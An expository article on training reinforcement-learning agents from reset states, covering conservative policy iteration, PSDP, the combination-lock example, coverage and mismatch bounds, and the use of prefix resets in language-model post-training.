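# Resetting a policy to off-policy states in reinforcement learning, from PSDP and Go-Explore to post-training of language models

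## What a reset is and why it can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying it many times and collecting rewards. Each try normally begins at the start of the task, such as the opening position in chess, the entrance to a maze, or the point right after the question when writing an answer. But we can also reset the learner to a position partway through the task that someone or something else reached, and let it continue from there with its own moves. The theory of doing this dates to the early 2000s, and the idea has returned in the last few years in the training of language models. We still need to explain which positions are worth starting from and why practicing from them should improve play from the ordinary start.

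### States, policies and values

A state s is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, and an action a is one of the choices available in that state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of a policy from start to finish, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. Actions can earn numerical rewards, and the learner aims for a high average total per episode. In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

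Three quantities describe how good a position or a move is. The value V^π(s) is the total reward a learner can expect from state s onward if it follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

So the advantage measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines all three for endless episodes with discounted rewards; the versions here are for a fixed horizon.

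We write d^π(s) for the probability that an episode played with π from the ordinary start passes through s. (The state includes the step number, so no state occurs twice in one episode.) A learner that only plays its own episodes gathers data from each state in proportion to d^π(s), so it gathers almost none from states where d^π(s) is close to zero, even if they are important.

### Resets and their lookalikes

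A reset starts an episode from a chosen intermediate state instead of the task's own start. An off-policy state is one that another policy reached and that the policy in training might reach rarely or never. The other policy can be a human demonstrator, a different model or an earlier version of the learner. The part of the episode that leads to the reset state is the roll-in, and the part the learner then plays is the roll-out. In older papers, "reset" often just means going back to the fixed starting position.

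"Reset" also has an unrelated meaning in deep learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "resetting" for periodically reinitializing the last few layers of the agent's neural network to counter overfitting to early experience. *AltNet* (2025) treats such resets as one family of remedies for networks that have lost their ability to learn. These resets don't change the state an episode starts from.

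Resetting is similar to experience replay, in which the learner stores old transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and updates on them again. But a reset requires storing only what is needed to return to a state, and all experience after that point is new. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a replay buffer for updating the agent and a separate "history buffer" of states to return to.

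Replay also has a problem when the old data come from a very different policy. The usual fix is to reweight each stored action by how likely the current policy is to take it. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Seeds* that this corrects for the selected action but not for the context before it, which the current policy may almost never produce.

Finally, imitation trains the learner to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, whereas a reset can use those actions just to bring the learner to a state, without training it to reproduce them. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the opening of a correct solution, writes the rest itself, and learns only from what it wrote.

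### Four kinds of access

What a learner can do with resets depends on which states it is allowed to start from. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, the learner submits a policy and gets back one episode from the usual start, with no choice of starting state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines four stronger forms of access to the environment.

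- With a generative model, the learner names any state and any action, including ones it has never come across, and receives a sample of the reward and the next state.
- With a local simulator, the learner can return to any state it has already encountered and play on from there.
- With a reset distribution μ, the learner can ask for a starting state drawn at random from μ, which has a separate part μ_h for each step h, or it can start in the ordinary way. It cannot ask for one particular state.
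- With hybrid resets, the learner has both μ and a local simulator, so it can draw a state from μ and then go back to that same state as often as it likes.

A generative model can do anything a local simulator can, since states already seen are a subset of all states. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, ranked resets from μ below a generative model, because the learner cannot pick its states, and above online play. But a well-chosen μ gives the learner a hint about which states matter, which a generative model does not, even though it lets the learner query any state. Kakade advised choosing a μ that matches the states an optimal policy visits.

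Generative models are mostly a theoretical tool. Yin and colleagues give the example of a robotic arm, where querying an arbitrary state requires knowing which combinations of position and velocity are physically possible. A local simulator avoids this problem because it returns only to states that have already occurred, which must be physically possible.

The learner can normally reset only during training. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) concentrates on policies that can run without the simulator afterwards. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaGo kept searching from intermediate positions during play.

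### Where a reset is cheap

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new state is the old text with that token at the end. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, describe such transitions as simple, known and deterministic, and conclude that resets take no extra effort. To reset the model, one feeds it the prompt and a prefix, meaning the first part of an answer, and lets it continue. The prefix can come from any source, because any string of text is a legal state. Even the generative model, which allows a reset to any state and is hard to provide for a robot arm, is therefore available here.

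Resetting a language model to a prefix takes a little computation, because the model has to process the prefix before it can continue. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, also cautions that feeding text back in can differ from resuming the decoder's original internal state. This difference matters for replicating an earlier run exactly, but it seems minor for training from a chosen prefix.

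Restoring a simulator requires saving more information. For the physics simulator MuJoCo, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) saves joint positions, velocities, the simulation clock, the state of the random-number generator, the count of elapsed steps, and the running statistics that normalize observations and rewards. Atari games need a copy of the emulator's state and the stack of recent frames the agent observes. Restoring this saved state uses no interaction with the environment.

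Agents that operate computers fall somewhere in between. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, saves the file system and the conversation so far after each turn, because the machine's state and the agent's memory must come from the same moment. A reset then boots a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk. *RippleCP* (2026) measured a lighter scheme for coding agents that archives workspace files and the conversation but not running processes. On average, saving a checkpoint took 4.38 seconds and restoring one took 9.69 seconds. These times are tolerable, but they add up if training needs many thousands of restores.

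The outside world is harder to reset. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) checkpoints whole containers, including browser memory, for agents that use graphical interfaces, but it has to close existing network connections when restoring them. It doesn't guarantee that events after a restore will unfold identically when external services are involved. Replaying the agent's earlier actions doesn't solve this, because a replay can diverge at any command that depends on the network, as *SecondChance* (2026) notes. Some actions on a live system also can't be undone. For example, restoring an agent's disk doesn't recall an email it has sent.

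Resetting a physical robot to the middle of a task is also difficult, because someone has to return the arm and every object to their earlier positions. If a cup was in mid-air, they also have to reproduce its velocity.

### The combination lock

Researchers use a standard toy problem to show why the starting state matters so much. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. The problem is a lock with, for example, 20 steps, each offering one right action and one wrong one. The right action leads to the next step, and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is a 1 for getting all 20 steps right.

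A learner that picks actions at random succeeds with probability 1/2^20, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Half of its episodes end on the first action, and the average episode lasts about two actions. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) puts the chance of reaching the reward at about one in a million for its 20-step version of the problem.

Now suppose the learner uses a policy gradient method, as most reinforcement learning of language models does. The method runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions from the higher-reward episodes more likely. If the batch is 1,000 random episodes, there is about a 99.9% chance that none of them opens the lock. Every reward is then 0, so the estimated gradient is zero.

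Kakade called this kind of failure the variance trap. The estimate of zero is close in size to the true gradient, which is tiny, but it gives no direction for updating the policy. Using another policy to reach the reward and then reweighting the data doesn't help much either, because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

For a standard policy with one adjustable number per state and action, Agarwal and colleagues show that the exact gradient for an action is proportional to d^π(s) × π(a|s) × A^π(s, a). These factors are how often the learner is in the state, how often it takes the action there, and the action's advantage. Under random play π(a|s) is always 1/2, so the gradient varies only with the product of the other two.

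| Step | Chance of getting there | Advantage of the right action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 1/32,768 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 11 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 16 | 1/32,768 | 1/32 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 1/2 | 1/1,048,576 |

The product is the same at every step. The learner always reaches step 1, but taking the right action there barely raises its expected return, because it will very probably fail later. Taking the right action at step 20 would raise the return a great deal, but the learner almost never gets there. So the gradient is tiny at every step, even without sampling noise. For longer chains with four actions, Agarwal and colleagues report that the gradient and many of its higher derivatives are exponentially small in H for a large share of policies.

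A learner that recorded every fatal action and never repeated one would open the lock within 21 episodes. In the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the need for something like 2^H episodes applies to algorithms that do not adapt their exploration to what they have seen. But a record of fatal actions works only if the same states keep coming back. In a task where each state is a camera image or a page of reasoning, nearly every state is new, so the learner has to generalize from the states it has seen.

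### Two ways a reset might help

Resets could help, first, because the learner doesn't have to find a useful state by exploring. A learner that is reset to step 11 of the lock starts there in every episode, instead of reaching it in one episode out of 1,024. Methods without resets can also steer the learner towards unfamiliar states, for instance by adding a reward bonus for novelty, but as Yin and colleagues observe, the learner must still travel from the start to an interesting state each time it needs data from there.

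The other possible benefit is better credit assignment, which means working out which decisions affected the outcome. When a model writes a long solution and gets the answer wrong, a single reward of 0 at the end doesn't show which step caused the error. A reset makes it possible to return to a point in the solution and sample several continuations. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of intermediate states this way, averaging the rewards of fresh continuations. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a certain step, but only one of eight succeeds from just after it, that step is very likely the mistake.

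*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adds that a reset is useful for this purpose only where a strictly better action exists. If every continuation fails, or every one succeeds, comparing them does not show which action is better.

A reset can provide one of these benefits without the other. A learner that returns to a state from its own recent episode may find out which move was bad, but it has not reached anywhere new. Resetting to an off-policy state can put the learner somewhere it would almost never reach on its own, though it still has to learn how to get there.

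Training from states other than the ordinary start changes what the learner is optimizing. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) warn that when the class of possible policies is restricted, the best policy for the new starting states may not be the best one for the old. A simpler version of this problem arises with the lock. A learner that has practised from step 11 until it never errs, but still guesses on the first ten steps, opens the lock from the ordinary start only once in 1,024 episodes, even though that is a thousandfold improvement. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), an early algorithm with guarantees, addresses this problem by learning the last step first and then moving the starting point back one step at a time.

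## The first guarantees: conservative policy iteration and PSDP

PSDP builds on conservative policy iteration (CPI), which Kakade and Langford introduced a year earlier in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). They had concluded that neither of the two standard methods of the time was guaranteed to produce a good policy after a reasonable number of updates.

One of these methods was greedy policy iteration, in which the learner estimates the value of each action under its current policy, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state at once. If its value estimates are off by at most e in any state, the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2γe/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so rewards count over roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99,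 this loss can reach 198 times the estimation error. It can be this large because switching actions everywhere also changes which states the learner visits, and its estimates may be bad in the new ones.

The other method, policy gradient, stalled on the combination lock because it weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. Kakade and Langford also show that training can make this weighting worse. In their two-state example, the policy starts out spending 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. The gradient updates first make the policy more likely to stay in the more common state, so it learns even less about the other one. The share of time it spends in that other state drops as low as one in ten million, and the average reward hardly changes for a very long time.

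### Small steps from a fixed set of starting states

Kakade and Langford therefore give the learner a reset distribution μ, which they call a restart distribution. They measure a policy π by J_μ(π), its average value over starting states drawn from μ, instead of by J(π), its average value from the ordinary start. If μ is spread widely, an improvement in a state that π rarely reaches still counts toward J_μ(π). Some policy is optimal from every state, so it maximizes both measures.

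CPI also needs a way to find better actions, so Kakade and Langford assume a subroutine, the approximate greedy policy chooser, that proposes a new policy π′. They score π′ by its policy advantage G, which is the average advantage of the actions π′ would take in the states reached by starting from μ and following the current policy π. The chooser has to return a policy whose G is within ε of the highest possible. A regression that predicts advantages with an average error of ε/2 is good enough. This is much easier than keeping the error small in every state, and ordinary supervised learning provides this kind of accuracy.

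CPI doesn't switch to π′ outright. It mixes a little of π′ into the current policy:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

If values are rescaled to lie between 0 and the largest reward R, the improvement is at least

J_μ(π_new) − J_μ(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × (G − 2αR/(1 − γ))

The term with G is what the learner would gain if the new actions did not change which states it visits. The subtracted term accounts for that change. By step t, the mixed policy has taken at least one action from π′ with probability 1 − (1 − α)^t, and after that it may be in states that π would not have reached. The first term is proportional to α and the second to α², so a small enough step always improves the policy if G is positive. Choosing α = (1 − γ)G/4R guarantees an improvement of at least G²/8R.

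These steps can be tiny. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and G = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy chooses one action in 4,000. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Ask the chooser for a policy π′.
2. Estimate G to within ε/3, using episodes that start from μ.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in some of π′ and go back to step 1.

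Each update raises J_μ by at least ε²/(72R). Since J_μ can't exceed R, CPI stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser, or 7,200 if R = 1 and ε = 0.1. When it stops, every policy has a G below 2ε. These guarantees hold with high probability, and the limit on calls doesn't depend on the number of states or on μ.

However, although every update improves J_μ, performance from the ordinary start can get worse along the way. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some ordinary starts into μ so that the learner might improve both, but they do not prove that it will.

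### From the reset states back to the ordinary start

To see why the final policy should do well from the ordinary start, we need an identity that compares any two policies. Kakade and Langford prove it for discounted rewards, and the version for a fixed horizon H is simpler. Let s_1, …, s_H and r_1, …, r_H be the states and rewards of one episode played with π′, and set V^π(s_{H+1}) = 0 because the episode is then over. We can write the total reward as

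r_1 + … + r_H = V^π(s_1) + Σ_h [r_h + V^π(s_{h+1}) − V^π(s_h)]

because all the added values cancel. Once we know the state and the action at step h, the average of r_h + V^π(s_{h+1}) is Q^π(s_h, a_h). So each bracket is, on average, the advantage of the action that π′ took. Averaging over many episodes of π′ gives the performance difference identity:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A^π(s, a)

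The right side uses the advantages of the old policy π but the states that π′ visits. In the lock, let π be random play and let π′ always pick the right action. Then π′ visits all 20 correct positions, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,048,576, or just under 1. Half of the difference comes from step 20, which random play almost never reaches. If we weight the same advantages by random play's visits instead, they add up to only 0.00002, so a learner that uses only its own states would estimate that almost no improvement is possible.

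Now let π* be an optimal policy. The best action in a state is never worse than the policy's average there, so its advantage is at least zero. We can therefore replace the optimal policy's states with those of μ, at the price of a factor C:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Σ_s d^π*(s) max_a A^π(s, a) ≤ C × Σ_s μ(s) max_a A^π(s, a)

The mismatch coefficient C is the largest value of d^π*(s)/μ(s) over all states, and it measures how well μ covers the states that the optimal policy visits. If μ matches the optimal policy's visits, C is 1. If half of the draws from μ land in states the optimal policy never visits and the rest match its visits, C is 2. If μ is uniform over a million states, C can be as high as a million. If μ never produces some state that the optimal policy visits, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

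If a policy has little left to gain in any state that a good policy visits, it can't be much worse than that good policy overall. This argument doesn't require the learner to reach those states by itself during training. That is the basic reason why training from off-policy states can improve performance from the usual start.

CPI's final loss is at most 2εC/(1 − γ)², where C now compares discounted visits. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the discounted form of the identity. The other arises because CPI controls advantages over all the states it passes through after a reset, and the reset states may be only a fraction 1 − γ of them. Kakade and Langford point out that a spread-out μ works best when the optimal policy visits much of the state space.

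### PSDP: learning the last step first

Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, published PSDP in 2003, and Kakade's thesis of the same year contains the same algorithm. Instead of taking small steps with one policy, PSDP learns a separate decision rule for each step of the episode and fixes each one for good. It needs a reset distribution for every step, which Bagnell and colleagues call a baseline distribution. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a version that works from samples:

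```
Input: reset distributions μ_1, ..., μ_H
       policy class Π
       number of episodes per step n

for h = H, H-1, ..., 1:
    repeat n times:
        reset to a state s drawn from μ_h
        take an action a chosen uniformly at random
        follow the frozen rules π_{h+1}, ..., π_H to the end
        record s, a and the total reward v
    π_h = the rule in Π with the highest estimated reward
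          (add up v over the episodes where a = π(s))
    freeze π_h

return π_1, ..., π_H
```

At the last step, the learner only has to find the action with the best immediate reward. At each earlier step, the policy for all later steps is already fixed, so each round is a one-step decision problem that supervised learning can solve. For problems with two actions, Bagnell and colleagues turn it into classification. They estimate the value of both actions from each sampled state, label the state with the better action, and weight the example by how much better it is. Their method has to try both actions from the same state, so it needs a simulator that can return there. The version above needs only one episode from each sampled state.

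The backward order also makes the analysis easy, because the value of an action at step h depends only on the rules for later steps, which PSDP has already fixed. If the remaining advantages at step h are small when PSDP chooses π_h, they stay small. Kakade observes that ordinary discounted policy iteration lacks this property. Even an exact greedy update need not bring any advantage to zero, because the update also changes the policy's later behaviour and therefore the action values.

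### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1, and that each π_h comes within ε of the best rule in Π on states drawn from μ_h. Then for every reference policy π_ref that uses a rule from Π at each step, Bagnell and colleagues prove

J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) − Hε − Σ_h Σ_s |μ_h(s) − d_h^ref(s)|

where d_h^ref(s) is the probability that π_ref is in state s at step h. So PSDP competes with any policy in the class that visits roughly the states in μ.

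The performance difference identity expresses the gap in value between π_ref and π as a sum over steps. The term for step h is the value of taking π_ref's action and then following PSDP's frozen rules, minus the value of following PSDP's rules from step h onward, averaged over the states π_ref visits at that step. Because values lie between 0 and 1, averaging over draws from μ_h instead changes the term by at most the total difference between the two distributions. With draws from μ_h, the term is at most ε, because π_ref's rule for step h is in Π and no rule in Π beats π_h by more than ε on those draws. Summing over the H steps gives the result.

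This bound adds a penalty for the mismatch, whereas the CPI bound multiplies the error by C, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose that half of the draws from μ_h are useless at each of 20 steps. Then C is only 2, but the added penalty is 20, which makes the bound vacuous for values between 0 and 1. Now suppose that μ matches the reference policy's state distribution, except that at one step it misses a state the policy visits once in a thousand episodes. Then C is infinite, but the added penalty is about 0.002. Kakade calls the additive bound somewhat weak and compares it to a similar guarantee in supervised learning, for a classifier trained on one distribution and tested on another. In practice, both usually do better than the bound.

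PSDP also has a multiplicative guarantee, but it requires policy completeness, which means that the policy class contains the one-step improvement of every policy in it. Under this assumption, Krishnamurthy and colleagues bound the loss by H × C times a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√n. The number of episodes needed therefore grows with the square of C and with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, but not with the number of states. They define coverage over all policies in the class, although their proof uses it only for the optimal one.

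By contrast, an earlier method by Kearns, Mansour and Ng needs no μ. It builds a tree of every action sequence from the start state, which takes on the order of A^H samples for A actions, or more than a million for the lock. PSDP avoids this exponential growth because the user supplies μ, which specifies which states to start from.

That information can also make a hard computation easy. Bagnell and colleagues consider problems in which the learner sees only part of the state and has no memory. Finding the best policy for such a learner is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. But if μ matches the states visited by the best memoryless policy that has a separate rule for each step, exact PSDP finds an optimal policy of that kind in polynomial time.

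### Mazes, a walking robot and two poles

Bagnell and colleagues tested PSDP on three kinds of problem, including mazes in which a robot senses only which neighbouring cells are open, so different cells can look identical. The score for the mazes is the number of steps to the goal, summed over all starting cells.

| Maze | PSDP, uniform μ | PSDP, repeated with updated μ | Best fixed rule without memory | Best possible with memory |
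|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 21 | 21 | never reaches the goal from some cells | 18 |
| McCallum's maze | 55 | 48 | never reaches the goal from some cells | 39 |
| Sutton's maze | 412 | 412 | 416 | at least 408 |

A fixed rule here always takes the same action for the same observation. It fails in the hallway because the middle cells all look alike and the goal may be to the left or the right. PSDP can use a different rule at each step, so it goes right for a while and then left. For the "repeated" column, Bagnell and colleagues ran PSDP again with μ based on the states the first policy visited. They note that this can never make the result worse, and in McCallum's maze it cut the total from 55 to 48. These problems are tiny, though, and each run took less than a second.

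The walking robot is closer to the later uses of resets, because PSDP trained from states that another policy had reached. The robot is a simulated two-legged machine without knees that swings along a bar, and the learner controls the torque at its hip. A simpler policy search had already produced a controller that could walk, and Bagnell and colleagues used its trajectories to supply the states for μ. Both controllers kept the robot walking, but PSDP's had 31% less cost per step, where the cost covers deviations from the target speed and the effort used. PSDP could even make the robot walk without observing anything, by learning a fixed sequence of torques, although the gait was worse and less robust.

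In the last experiment, PSDP had to balance two poles on a moving cart over 2,000 steps. Bagnell and colleagues drew the reset states from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the balanced position, so no policy had to reach them first. With 5,000 samples per round, PSDP learned a controller that kept both poles up. This shows that PSDP can work over a long horizon, but they report no comparison with another method on this task, so it is unclear how efficient PSDP is.

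### The lock, solved backwards

PSDP usually solves the 20-step lock within 200 episodes if someone supplies the correct position at each step. The learner resets to step 20 and tries 10 random actions. Each has a 1/2 chance of opening the lock, so the chance that all 10 fail is 1/1,024. Once an action works, the learner freezes it and moves back to step 19. The right action there leads to step 20, where the frozen action opens the lock, so each try again has a 1/2 chance of earning the reward. After 20 rounds of 10 episodes, the chance that the learner has found every correct action is (1 − 1/1,024)^20, or about 98%. Random play from the ordinary start needed over a million episodes to see the reward once.

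The advantage grows with the length of the lock. A 100-step lock needs 13 tries per step, or 1,300 episodes, for a similar chance of success, while random play would need about 2^100.

The 200-episode figure depends on good coverage. If only one reset state in ten is a correct position and the others are dead ends, the learner needs about 135 tries per step for the same reliability, or 2,700 episodes in total. If μ leaves out the correct position at step 12, the learner has to guess what to do there. If it guesses wrong, no action at steps 1 to 11 can lead to a reward.

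The solution also depends on being able to reset and on having a rich enough policy class at each step. The lock makes the second condition easy to meet, since the learner can store one action per step. In general, the class has to contain a good response to whatever rules PSDP has already fixed, including imperfect ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that both PSDP and CPI can fail when the class is only guaranteed to contain an optimal policy.

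Finally, the reset states here show where the correct path runs but not which actions stay on it. The learner still has to find each action by trial and error, but it gets a useful signal for each one because it already acts correctly at every later step.

### Which algorithm is better?

CPI and PSDP rely on the same kind of coverage, but they differ greatly in how much computation they need. Scherrer (2014) compared them in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* by adapting PSDP to endless tasks with discounting. His version repeatedly adds a new rule to the front of the sequence and can use the same μ at every step. Both algorithms have bounds that depend on C for the optimal policy alone. The bound for standard approximate policy iteration requires μ to cover the states reached by any sequence of policies, so its constant can be infinite even when C is small.

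*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) gives the constants explicitly. The table uses them for a problem with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, where values can reach 10. It assumes ε = 0.01 and a perfect μ with C = 1.

| | CPI | PSDP for endless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations in the guarantee | up to 64.8 million | 77 |
| Largest possible loss | 2.0 | 7.7 |
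| Policies to store | one per iteration | one per iteration |

CPI has a somewhat better bound on the loss than PSDP, but it may need nearly a million times as many iterations. The number of iterations grows as 1/ε² for CPI but only as log(1/ε) for PSDP. CPI's iteration bound is a worst case, but when Scherrer ran the original algorithm on a problem with 100 states, it took several million iterations to stop.

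He therefore left it out of his main experiments and tested two faster variants, one searching for a good step size and the other always using α = 0.1. On about 800 small random problems, these variants and PSDP performed similarly on average, and all did better than standard approximate policy iteration. PSDP's results varied the least. In the other paper's preliminary experiments, fixed-step CPI had the best average, but PSDP was again the most consistent. The large gap in the theory therefore comes largely from CPI's cautious step sizes, and a practical version can avoid most of it.

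In comparing the two algorithms, Scherrer assumes that both can find a nearly greedy policy with the same error ε. This may be harder for one than for the other, since CPI searches among mixtures of policies and PSDP among deterministic rules.

### What policy gradients need from the starting distribution

Neither algorithm became the standard way to train neural networks. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, suggest this is probably because both must keep every policy they produce, so the final policy grows with each iteration. A policy gradient method updates a single set of parameters, but it still depends on where episodes start, and the same mismatch coefficient appears in its analysis.

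Agarwal and colleagues separate the distribution μ of starting states used for training from the distribution ρ used for evaluation. For a policy with one adjustable probability per state and action, they prove that the policy's value under ρ falls below the optimum by at most C/(1 − γ) times the largest improvement predicted by the gradient under μ. Here C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state when started from ρ to that state's probability under μ. When C is small and the gradient predicts little improvement, the policy must be nearly optimal under ρ. When C is very large, the gradient may predict little improvement only because training rarely reaches some states that the optimal policy visits.

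Their upper bound on the number of gradient steps grows with C², so a μ with ten times the mismatch can require a hundred times as many steps. For the softmax policies common in practice, they prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches an optimal policy if μ gives every state some probability. They left open whether this condition is necessary.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a table of all states, the natural policy gradient needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, whatever the starting distribution. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 steps. The method rescales the gradient to account for how the parameters affect the policy's action probabilities. This rescaling cancels the effect of rare visits only if the learner knows the advantages in rarely visited states. A learner that has to estimate them from episodes can't do so for step 20 of the lock until it reaches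 that step. When Agarwal and colleagues allow for estimation and a limited policy class, coverage matters again.

*Structure Matters* (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. It adds one step at a time to the front of the episode, as PSDP does, but trains the rule for that step with a policy gradient. The number of gradient steps in its guarantee grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, whereas ordinary softmax policy gradient can need a number exponential in 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients. Part of the benefit is that the later rules stay fixed, so the values the learner has to estimate don't keep changing as it trains.

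Theoretical work still uses PSDP, often as one part of a larger algorithm. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) runs it with policy covers, which are sets of policies that together reach the relevant parts of the state space. The algorithm learns these covers as it runs and takes its starting states from them, so no one has to supply μ in advance. However, it must then do the exploration that a given μ would have made unnecessary.

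## What a good reset distribution cannot guarantee

PSDP's efficient guarantee needs a reset distribution with good coverage and a policy class that is complete, meaning it contains the one-step improvement of each of its members. Krishnamurthy and colleagues worked out what happens when either is missing, and most of their results are negative.

### Two conditions on coverage, two on the class

The concentrability of μ is the largest ratio d_h^π(s)/μ_h(s) over all steps, all states and all policies in the class. The mismatch coefficient C is the same maximum taken for the optimal policy only. Coverability is the lowest concentrability that any distribution could achieve. It depends only on the environment and the class, so it can be low even if nobody knows which distribution achieves it.

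The combination lock shows the difference between coverability and the concentrability of a supplied μ. Suppose μ puts half its probability at each step on the correct position and half on the dead end. No policy visits a state with probability above 1, so no ratio exceeds 2, and the lock's coverability is at most 2. But if a user supplies a μ that leaves out the correct position at step 12, its concentrability is infinite. Some environments have no good μ. If every sequence of actions led to its own state, step 20 would have 524,288 states, and for each one, some policy would reach it with certainty. Any μ would give at least one of those states a probability of 1/524,288 or less.

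Realizability is a weaker condition than completeness because it only requires the policy class to contain an optimal policy. Suppose a class contains only "always left" and "always right", and always going right is optimal. This class is realizable, but it may not be complete. If the learner will go left later on, the best move now might be right in some states and left in others, and neither policy in the class does that.

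We call learning efficient if the number of episodes is polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, the coverage coefficient, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of policies. The logarithm matters a lot because a 20-step lock has about a million possible action sequences, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 14.

### When nobody supplies the distribution

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a learner that only has a policy class cannot, in general, find a good μ by itself, even if one exists. This holds even when the class is complete, the coverability is 2 and the learner has a generative model, the strongest form of access. In some environments, any deterministic algorithm that returns a near-optimal policy from the class needs 2^Ω(H) samples, a number exponential in H.

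The proof uses a lock whose positions the learner cannot recognize. Each position appears as one of an enormous number of images, so the learner almost never sees the same image twice, and recording which actions were fatal does not help. The lock is a Block MDP, an environment with a small number of hidden states in which each observation can come from only one of them.

With a generative model, the learner can name any image and try an action there. The construction makes this unlikely to help by giving the correct position at each step 2^H possible images and the dead end 2^(2H). With H = 20, an image picked at random shows the correct position about once in a million tries. Even then, the learner can't tell that it has found the correct position unless it plays every remaining action correctly.

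*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) presents this result alongside a worst-case bound. The spanning capacity of a policy class is its highest coverability in any environment with the given states, actions and horizon. With a generative model or a local simulator, the number of samples needed in the worst environment grows in proportion to the spanning capacity. For the class of all fixed action sequences, the spanning capacity is exponential in H, because in some environments every sequence leads to its own state. The image lock is simpler than those environments, since two groups of hidden states are enough to describe it, but a policy learner can't take advantage of this and still needs the worst-case number of samples.

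### When the class lacks the optimal policy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that when the class is not realizable, the learner can again need 2^Ω(H) episodes, even with a good μ whose concentrability is 6.

They add distractor states to the image lock. μ includes these states, but the learner can't reach them from the ordinary start. At each step after the first, a quarter of the draws from μ are correct positions, a quarter are distractors and half are dead ends. The distractors behave just like the correct positions until the final action, where the rewards are swapped. In dead ends, the reward is a coin flip.

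Suppose the learner resets to a state drawn from μ and plays the correct sequence to the end. It wins from every correct position (1/4 of draws), loses from every distractor (1/4), and wins half the time from dead ends (1/2), so it wins half of its episodes overall. If it gets only the final action wrong, it wins from the distractors and loses from the correct positions, so it still wins half. Any other sequence ends in a dead end and also wins half the time. The results of these episodes therefore carry no information about which sequence is right, and the learner can only guess from the ordinary start.

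The optimal policy takes different final actions in correct positions and in distractors. The class contains only fixed sequences, so it excludes this policy, and the proof depends on that exclusion.

### How PSDP fails with a realizable class

PSDP can fail in as few as two steps when the policy class contains an optimal policy but is not complete. The example below reproduces the averages from one given by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The class contains two rules at each step, "always 0" and "always 1", and γ is a small number such as 0.001.

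| State | Share of μ at that step | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, the ordinary start (step 1) | 1/4 | go to B | go to A |
| U, unreachable (step 1) | 3/4 | go to A | go to Z |
| A (step 2) | 1/2 | reward 1 | reward 1 |
| B (step 2) | 1/2 − γ | reward 0 | reward 0 |
| Z (step 2) | γ | reward 0 | reward 1 |

Always taking action 1 is optimal from every state, so the class is realizable. The concentrability is 4, because every policy always starts in S, while μ starts there a quarter of the time. U and Z don't affect it, since no policy reaches them from S.

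PSDP begins with step 2. Averaged over μ, action 0 earns 1/2 and action 1 earns 1/2 + γ. The two rules differ only in Z, which makes up one draw in a thousand. With 1,000 episodes, the noise in the estimates is far larger than γ, so PSDP picks action 0 about 49% of the time.

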